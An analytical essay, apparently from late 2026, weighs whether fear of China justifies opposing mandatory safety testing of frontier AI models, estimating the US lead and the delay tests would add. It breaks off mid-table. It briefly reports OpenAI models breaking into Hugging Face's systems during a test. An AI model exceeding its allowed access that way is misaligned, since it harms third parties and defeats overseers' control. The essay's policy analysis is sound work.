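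OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later. The immediate reason was that he had shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, including a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed anything sensitive, that sharing such documents was normal, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

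OpenAI denied this. According to NDTV, a spokesperson said the concerns he had raised internally and with the board did not lead to his dismissal. The spokesperson said the company shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Woo and Palazzolo, who first reported the dismissal, wrote that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information.

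Unlike the statements about China and Google, these two accounts conflict. They explain the same dismissal, and both sides were in a position to know the reason. The memo cannot have been both a major reason for the firing and no reason at all. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without the company's records. Office politics may also have mattered. Woo and Palazzolo describe Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

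Aschenbrenner had interests of his own. Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* came out on the day Aschenbrenner published a series of essays urging America to beat China to superintelligence. He was also setting up an investment firm at the time, and Fortune (2025) describes how he turned the essays into a hedge fund's strategy. According to Transformer, the fund came to manage more than $1.5 billion and mostly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres, which should do well if people believe in the race he described. But he says he wrote the memo while still an employee and received an official warning for it, so the later profits are a poor reason to dismiss the memo.

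If his account is right, OpenAI's leaders reacted badly to a warning about the same danger the company later stressed to the White House. That partly supports the view that executives are insincere, but leaders can fear Chinese spies and still resent an employee who bypasses them. Some of OpenAI's leaders had also praised the memo before it reached the board.

His case also bears on the reading that blames the reporting. He was an insider who worked on safety and talked about China constantly, so at least some safety staff did think about it. However, he blamed China for a risk of theft and did not say that it had caused any rushed test.

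Two investors made a similar complaint about security. According to Hetzner, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" in March 2024, and Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets. Neither was neutral, since Musk was suing OpenAI and Andreessen was mocking its decision to keep its research closed. Andreessen's position is also awkward, because a Chinese lab doesn't have to steal an open-weight model. He could answer that if China will get the secrets anyway, Americans might as well have them too.

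All these criticisms date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how well any lab protects its models now.

### Chip exports and Chinese access

Advanced chips are one of China's main shortages. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem" but that bans on advanced chips were. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, but also pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient models. An executive who wants to keep China behind therefore has good reason to support the restrictions.

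Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, according to Transformer. OpenAI also asked the White House to keep China in the group of countries barred from American AI. These positions are consistent with the labs' public statements about China, but export controls also benefit American labs commercially, so supporting them is weak evidence that the labs are sincere.

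Nvidia has the opposite interest because it makes the chips. It called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls. A company that warns Congress about China while trying to sell chips there may look hypocritical.

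Selling chips to China has a reasonable defense, however. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, it is better for Chinese models to depend on American chips than for China to build its own. Someone who believes this can sincerely fear China and still oppose export controls. The argument also favors Nvidia's sales, so one can't tell from the company's position whether concern about China or commercial interest matters more to it.

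Meta's conduct is harder to defend. It funded the American Edge Project, a group that ran advertisements warning of an AI race with China and whose head argued that state AI laws would let China "surge ahead". At the same time, a trade association to which Meta belongs was resisting stronger chip controls. If a patchwork of state laws could help China overtake America, selling China more chips, its scarcest resource, should be more worrying. The trade association doesn't necessarily speak for every member on every issue, and Meta could adopt Sacks's argument. But in both disputes Meta supported the position that left technology companies freer.

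Washington has also been inconsistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites repeated relaxations of the chip controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions, as a sign that the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race.

Refusing to sell AI to Chinese customers would be a more demanding test for a lab, because the lab itself would lose the revenue. OpenAI's early leaders did badly on a similar test. Farrow told WNYC Studios that they considered a plan to offer the company's future technology to the highest bidder among world powers, playing China, Russia and the United States against each other. Some employees threatened to quit, and the plan went no further. OpenAI said the plan was one of many ideas it had considered for a time.

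Aschenbrenner discussed the auction plan in the same interview as his memo. According to Futurism, he imagined the sales pitch to governments as "if you don't do this, China will do it". A company that believed Chinese control of advanced AI would be a disaster should have rejected the idea immediately. But the idea dates from OpenAI's early years, when its technology was far less capable, and people often float ideas they later find embarrassing. By 2025 the company was asking Washington to keep China out.

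No single explanation fits all of this conduct. Anthropic's requests are consistent with its warnings, though they also help its business. OpenAI's leaders changed which enemy they named, which suggests that they picked reasons to suit the audience. The 2017 sales pitch and the auction plan suggest that they sometimes used fear of China without sharing it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. Every company therefore has a reason to repeat the story, whether or not it is true.

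### Whether China is in the same race

All four readings leave open whether executives are right about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that they are mostly wrong. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that a race to AGI exists but "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification.

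Amadori and colleagues quote his reasoning from an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. American labs openly want to build AGI first, but China, he argues, mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. Stories about a race for world dominance therefore come almost entirely from the West, often from people who would gain investment or looser rules if others believed them.

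Chinese policy gives him considerable support. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry, helping the economy and coping with an ageing population. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also not moved to gather the nation's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.

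Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent confirmation. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that Beijing has long treated AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they qualify this with "at any rate in public", and a secret programme would not appear in published plans.

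The strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have expressed the same ambition. Companies can race without a national plan, as American companies have shown. Chinese labs have also come close to the American frontier, as Kimi K3 showed.

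Official policy is less one-sided than the AI+ Initiative suggests. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reasonably considers this wording cautious, but it does put AGI on the government's agenda. Amadori and colleagues point to an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that Chinese authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to America in case someone pressed them for secrets or detained them. Such precautions suggest Beijing sees AI as strategically important, but not necessarily that it is aiming for AGI.

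Funding is the most difficult evidence to interpret. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and treats the difference as a sign that Chinese labs are not making a comparable effort. But the DeepSeek chief executive's remark about chips suggests another explanation. A lab that cannot buy the best chips has less use for $13 billion, and may spend little because of American controls rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that having fewer advanced chips and less capital keeps Chinese labs from betting everything on computing power.

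Some Chinese scientists also have a different goal. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for AGI research, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Their research could put China ahead in robots while it stayed behind in chatbots. An American executive who heard them talk about AGI might wrongly assume they were trying to build the same thing as OpenAI.

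Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the Chinese state has no known crash programme to build AGI is therefore well supported. He is less convincing if he means that American labs face no serious Chinese competitors. A company can lose its lead to a rival that only wants to sell good models cheaply, even if Beijing cares only about using AI in factories and hospitals.

He could also be right about China without showing that American executives are insincere. An executive who wrongly believes that China is racing to AGI may still hurry because of it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold, which could make the executive's belief true.

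## The race-based argument against testing mandates, premise by premise

Executives may cite China for selfish reasons and still be right that a testing mandate would help it. The race-based argument against mandates makes four claims:

1. Chinese labs are close behind American ones.
2. A mandate would slow American labs by enough to matter.
3. Chinese labs would not slow down by as much.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the tests would prevent.

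Anyone who accepts all four should oppose the mandate.

### The argument at its strongest

David Sacks put most of the argument into one post on X in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that the model showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that President Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His answer was "Obviously not". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which attacks this reasoning at length.

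Sacks did not explain why the lead matters so much, but other officials have tried to. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

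A careful defender can make the argument harder to refute by claiming less. They can concede that China may have strict AI rules of its own, and claim only that an American mandate would delay American labs more than Chinese ones. They can claim that this delay would make China more likely to take the lead, without claiming that it certainly would. They can also admit that tests prevent some harm.

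The argument's strength depends on the type of mandate. Prior approval could hold up a model for months, while a duty to publish test results might barely delay it. Even if prior approval is too risky, it doesn't follow that Congress should reject every testing law.

Supporters of the argument also disagree about how close China is. Bessent dismissed a question suggesting that China was catching up rapidly, according to Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. If he is right, a few weeks of tests would pose less risk to the US lead. Each week matters more if the lead is narrow, but a narrow lead might not last long even without a mandate.

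People who fear China can consistently support mandatory testing if they believe the tests would take little time or would prevent something even worse than a smaller American lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri notes, but Anthropic later supported mandatory testing under certain conditions.

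### What the labs' motives can and cannot show

The insiders' accounts of rushed launches refute none of the four claims. Even if OpenAI hurried every launch because of Google, Chinese models would be just as good, and a mandate would take just as long to satisfy. Rejecting a claim because the speaker profits from it is an ad hominem fallacy. The speaker may well be right, and the way to find out is to check the claim against the evidence.

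Motives do matter when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. If an executive would say that rules help China even if it weren't true, hearing it should not change anyone's mind, and neither should hearing it from five companies that would all save money under lighter rules.

This weakens the argument more on some claims than on others. Outsiders can compare American and Chinese models, so they do not have to rely on Altman's word for how close the race is. Chinese regulations are also public. When lab executives warn about the dangers of a Chinese lead, they know what their models can do but have no special expertise in foreign policy.

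Outsiders rely on the labs most when judging the premise that a mandate would cause a serious delay. Only people inside a company can easily see how long each test takes, which tests could run earlier and whether staff would start on the next model while waiting. An executive who gives the public one reason for hurrying and acts on another is an unreliable source on these points. Lawmakers should ask for schedules and test records instead of accepting a general warning about delay.

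Executives are more believable when they speak against their interests. When Altman warned in 2023 that an AI agency might help China, he was asking Congress to create one, so the remark gave senators a reason to doubt his proposal. That warning is better evidence that a mandate could cause delay than his similar warnings in 2025, when he was asking for light regulation.

The accounts of rushed launches count against another assumption, that labs already test as much as foreign competition allows. If that were true, every extra day of testing would reduce the lead over China. But if OpenAI chose 13 May for GPT-4o to upstage Google, as Fortune's sources said, it could probably have tested for another week without losing any of its lead over Chinese labs. OpenAI also postponed its open-weight models in 2025 over security concerns, even though Altman was publicly worried about Chinese open models.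 Both cases suggest that the company had some time to spare.

The insiders' accounts do not show how much time labs could spare for testing. A spare week before one launch does not prove that every lab could spare a month before every launch. All the detailed accounts of rushed tests concern OpenAI, and Chinese labs have become stronger since 2024.

### What China requires before a launch

Sacks was wrong if he meant that China left its AI companies alone. As Abiri explains, China adopted binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect that August. A company that wants to offer a service to the public must file information about its algorithms and go through a security assessment. Its service must also adhere to "core socialist values".

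Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from an earlier draft, along with an unrealistic demand that the models' output be accurate. Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". The rules apply only to products for the public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without going through these steps.

The rules have delayed at least one important launch. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while they completed its assessment, according to research by Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China feared the rules would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

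Approval became faster once companies knew which documents to submit. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models then got approval within weeks. Eleven companies had reportedly received approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. He uses Ernie Bot's wait to show that Chinese AI is no "wild west" and the later approvals to show that oversight can be quick. Both points are fair, but the later approvals are a better guide to the delay a Chinese lab faces now.

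These checks also have a different purpose from the tests American lawmakers propose. Abiri describes strict content rules in a system that prioritizes ideological control, but he describes no required test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. A chatbot could give orthodox answers about Chinese politics and still be able to break into a bank's computers. The security assessment may cover some of these dangers in practice, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese model before its release.

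Even strict Chinese rules would not offset the delay from a new American mandate. Any delay the Chinese rules cause is already part of Chinese labs' current lag, whereas a new mandate would delay only American labs. The existing Chinese rules therefore refute Sacks's remark, but not the more careful claim that a mandate would slow American labs more than Chinese ones.

A better objection is that some Chinese labs may depend on American releases. The US government has accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 Bessent called this unacceptable and said the United States could sanction those responsible, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). A lab normally can't distill an American model until it can use it, so if testing postponed the release by a month, the copying would start a month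 later too. How much this would slow Chinese labs depends on how heavily they rely on distillation, which the accusation does not establish.

Beijing might also slow the spread of its own models. Semafor reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading technology. Such limits could reduce the commercial pressure on American labs, but they would do little to slow research in China.

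### What the two governments agreed in 2026

China could remove much of the asymmetry by requiring similar tests. The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, but they have not agreed on any such requirement.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the U.S. and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The two countries held further AI talks in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That month, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, but that they still had plenty to discuss.

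After Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called this a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

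Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help the governments respond to an accident, but it does not oblige a company in either country to look for dangers beforehand.

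The talks came closest to testing on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An exchange of methods could still be useful, since Chinese companies might adopt tests voluntarily or Chinese regulators might later require them. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

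Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

After returning home, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a lab could release an untested chatbot without violating it.

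None of these accounts includes a promise by either government to require tests, accept a common standard or delay a release. For now, an American mandate would probably slow American labs more than Chinese ones, except where Chinese labs wait for American models to copy.

This premise may be true partly because both governments believe it. Abiri finds a similar, though narrower, reluctance to regulate in China, where Xi told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage people to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. If each government refuses to require tests because the other has not done so, each can cite the other's refusal as proof that it was right.

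### Losing the lead or releasing an untested model

A mandate would not force a choice between a Chinese victory and a disaster at home. It would change the probability of each. Let *p* be the amount by which the mandate raises the chance that the United States loses its lead, and *L* the harm if it does. Let *q* be the amount by which the tests lower the chance of a disaster caused by an American model, and *H* the harm of that disaster. The mandate does more harm than good if:

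p × L > q × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mandate raises the chance of losing the lead from 20% to 21% and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1.5%. Then *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.005, and the race-based argument succeeds if losing the lead would be more than half as bad as the disaster. But if the tests are quick and raise the chance of losing the lead to only 20.1%, the argument succeeds only if losing the lead would be more than five times as bad as the disaster.

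Two people can therefore agree about how bad a Chinese lead would be and still disagree about a mandate. The result of the comparison also depends on how good the tests are. A slow test that rarely detects problems could fail this comparison even if the danger it is meant to detect is enormous.

The harm of losing the lead is hard to estimate because "losing the lead" can mean very different things. If Chinese chatbots were slightly better for two months, American companies would lose some customers. If China gained AI that could disable American defences, the damage could be far worse and perhaps permanent. People who make the race-based argument usually have something like the second outcome in mind, but a short delay may be much more likely to cause the first.

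Cyberattacks are the most concrete danger that officials mention. In November, Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. He has a point, because defenders with a stronger model may find and repair flaws before attackers with a weaker one discover them. But defenders benefit only if they get the stronger model first and have time to use it. A fast public release could give it to attackers on the same day as defenders.

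The lead may also help Washington negotiate. In May, Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder. If Bessent is right, losing the lead could make an international safety agreement less likely. But the lead has little value in reaching an agreement unless the government uses it to obtain one.

An untested American model could cause some of the same harms that people fear from China. Foreign hackers could use it for attacks if its safeguards failed. It could also act dangerously on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

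Theft weakens the case for speed, because a thief would get the lab's latest progress along with any dangerous abilities the lab had failed to notice. Abiri points out that hackers obtained internal details of OpenAI's AI work in 2023, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked online the same year.

Testing can show a company how well it needs to protect a model from theft, though it cannot prevent the theft itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards only after evaluations had shown how good the model was at cyberattacks. A lab that skips such tests might give a very dangerous model only ordinary protection.

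A badly designed mandate could make theft easier, however. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a copy of the model, and that copy would give spies another target. Testers could avoid this by examining the model on the lab's own secure computers, though they would then depend more on the lab's cooperation.

A spy can also steal a model during training, before any test tied to the launch. This is another reason to require some tests earlier, as Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has proposed.

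The claim that losing the lead would be worse is therefore too general to justify rejecting every mandate. It is most convincing against long approval processes and least convincing against short tests for abilities that an enemy could steal or misuse.

### Abiri's case against the argument

Abiri calls the race-based argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that countries compete over AI. But he argues that giving up regulation would bring the security its supporters promise only if three assumptions were true, and he rejects all three: that a lead lasts, that regulation causes serious delay, and that being first brings more safety than danger.

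His evidence is strongest on how quickly leads disappear. By one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power. He says leads shrink because researchers take their knowledge to new jobs, many developers publish their models, and costs fall quickly. Running a model with a given level of ability cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. He argues that if rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

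He is less convincing about delay. He points out that a British scheme for testing financial products cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after reforms that began in 1992. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do.

Both examples compare a good approval process with a worse one. American AI labs do not need approval, so even an efficient process could slow them down. A 9.9-month review would last longer than the six-month lead that Senator Lummis described in 2025. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive, and estimates that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. His examples support setting deadlines and paying for enough reviewers, but they do not show that a mandate would cause no delay.

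Much of his discussion of near-term security is about disinformation. He recommends labels that show where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and legal liability. These may be sensible, but none of them involves testing a model before its release. His case for testing is stronger for biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, because the damage may be impossible to undo once such a model is in use.

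Abiri also answers three arguments for racing:

- **Democracies should build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values.** Abiri replies that other countries could steal or copy the model and remove its safeguards. He says that Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the news report he cites is from March 2023 and concerns the original LLaMA. The example still shows that a developer can lose control of a model.
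- **Researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe.** Abiri answers that researchers can study a model under controls. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to continue research on recombinant DNA under strict guidelines, and decades of work followed without a reported public health incident. A testing mandate could likewise let a lab study a model before selling it.
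- **A lead grows over time, while safety discoveries are free for everyone, so a country that slows down gains nothing.** Abiri cites the treaty against chemical weapons as evidence that early rules can benefit those who follow them. But many countries joined that treaty, whereas an American testing law would place no direct duty on labs that operate only in China.

The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead can be valuable even if rivals always catch up. If a lab stays six months ahead for ten years, Chinese labs eventually match each of its models, but its country has the better model throughout. A six-month lead could be decisive if AI begins to do most AI research and the leading system improves itself faster than its rivals do. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. He also writes of a "potentially irreversible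 advantage" from being the first to deploy weapons based on AGI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that leads do not last.

This reply helps the race-based argument, but it also makes testing more important. On this theory, a month's lead is so valuable because a leading system could improve itself in a few months. If that is true, a dangerous flaw could also carry over into its successors before anyone notices.

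## How much of the American lead a testing requirement would use up

A month of testing would use up a seventh of a seven-month lead, but half of a two-month one. Estimates from 2026 cover that whole range, and some give different leads over the same Chinese model.

### Estimates of the lead

To measure the lead in months, researchers usually score a Chinese model, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

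On 3 December, Raschka (2026) published one of the latest estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

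The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew over the next month without Kimi getting worse. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. The 93-day figure is also only the age of the score that Kimi matched, so Moonshot may need more or less time than that to reach 368.

The measured lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Raschka uses the day a lab publishes the model's weights, and puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so using the launch date would shorten the lag by about 11 days.

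Government testers found a longer lag. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

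DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models only two months old. CAISI found a larger gap, mainly because it used tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. On a private software benchmark, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. A lab can tune its model to public tests, and their questions can end up in its training data. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. But it is an American government body, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests.

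Other comparisons show the same split. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, close to DeepSeek's own figure.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it measures how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

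Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier may have moved faster than usual in early 2026. The method of matching individual models may also have shortened the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that labs release models at intervals, so an exact match is rare. An analyst has to compare a model with the next one above or below it, or fit a smooth line through all the scores.

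Mozilla favours open AI, but the 4.4-month estimate in its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is close to Epoch's, which used different data. The report relies on METR's measurements of the longest tasks, by human working time, that models can complete in half of their attempts. That length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although such trends often change.

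The lead may be larger in cybersecurity, the field that worries officials most. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20 cases. The testers used only a small set of tests and did not convert the scores into months. Their results contradict Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), which reported a month earlier that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones.

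Some widely quoted figures for the American lead measure performance, so they cannot be compared with the length of a safety test. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models. A gap that size could represent a week's work or a year's, depending on how fast performance scores are rising.

Experts also disagree about whether the lead is shrinking. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had ended the usual gap of 6–8 months. The Decoder reports that the British institute's estimate for open models has fallen more gradually, from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. But in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late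 November that Chinese models might fall up to 9 months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

These estimates suggest a lead of two to four months on public tests in late 2026. The lead is probably longer on tests that labs cannot prepare for, though CAISI's eight-month figure dates from the spring, before Kimi K3.

### What unreleased models hide

All these estimates compare models that people outside the labs can use, but a lab often has a better model it has not released. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

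According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and drew attention to the model's hacking abilities. In late June, more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos but the general public could not, thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

The estimated lead is much shorter if Mythos is left out. A contributor to the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* excluded it and put the lead at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. According to another comment, the best internal model matters more if AI is speeding up AI research, since a lab can use that model for research before selling it.

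Chinese labs may hold models back as well. The lead in research is therefore:

public lead + time American labs hold models back − time Chinese labs hold models back

If the public lead is three months, and American labs hold finished models for four months before release while Chinese labs hold theirs for one, the research lead is six months. These holding times are invented, because outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model.

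Under the formula, if a testing mandate made American labs hold each finished model for another month, the public lead would shrink by a month, even if their research continued exactly as before. This could mislead people who follow the published estimates, because a smaller public lead would not by itself prove that China had gained ground in research.

### How long tests would take

Most proposals that specify a length for testing allow about a month. The European Commission's guideline is at least 20 business days, which is at least 28 calendar days. The American executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

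Other rules, such as California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, set no such period. Full prior approval could take much longer. If a review took 9.9 months, the median for American drugs, it would last longer than almost every current estimate of the lead.

Only the testing time that a requirement adds counts against the American lead. A lab that already spends five business days on final tests would need 15 more to reach the European figure of 20, and a lab that already spends 20 would need none.

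### The delay arithmetic

Let *L* be the lead in months and *d* the number of months that a test adds to each release. How much of the lead the test uses up depends on what the lab's researchers do during the test.

Suppose the lab keeps working on the next model during the tests. It finishes one model in January and releases it in February, after a month of tests. It finishes the next in April, as it would have without the tests, and releases it in May. Each model reaches users a month late, but the delays do not add up, because no test postpones the start of the next project. The lab therefore loses *d* in availability only once. With *L* = 7 and *d* = 1, users have a six-month lead after the first test and after the tenth.

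If the lab instead stops all development during each test, its second model starts testing a month late and is released two months late. After *n* models, the delay is *n* × *d*, so one-month tests would use up a seven-month lead by the seventh model if Chinese labs keep their pace. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out about 12 weeks apart, according to Raschka's dates. A lab that spent 12 weeks developing each model and then stopped for a month to test it would release its seventh after a little over two years.

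None of SB 53, the EU's AI Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the June order requires a lab to stop developing its next model during a test. These rules would therefore mostly delay releases. They could also delay development somewhat, because testing occupies researchers and computers. If a test slowed other work by 10%, a month of testing would set development back about three days. Ten such tests would set it back about a month, in addition to delaying each release by a month.

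The table uses estimates of the public lead instead of the illustrative seven months, and shows how much of that lead a single release delay would use up.

| Estimate of the lead | 28 days (EU guidance) | 30 days (June order) | 90 days (earlier draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
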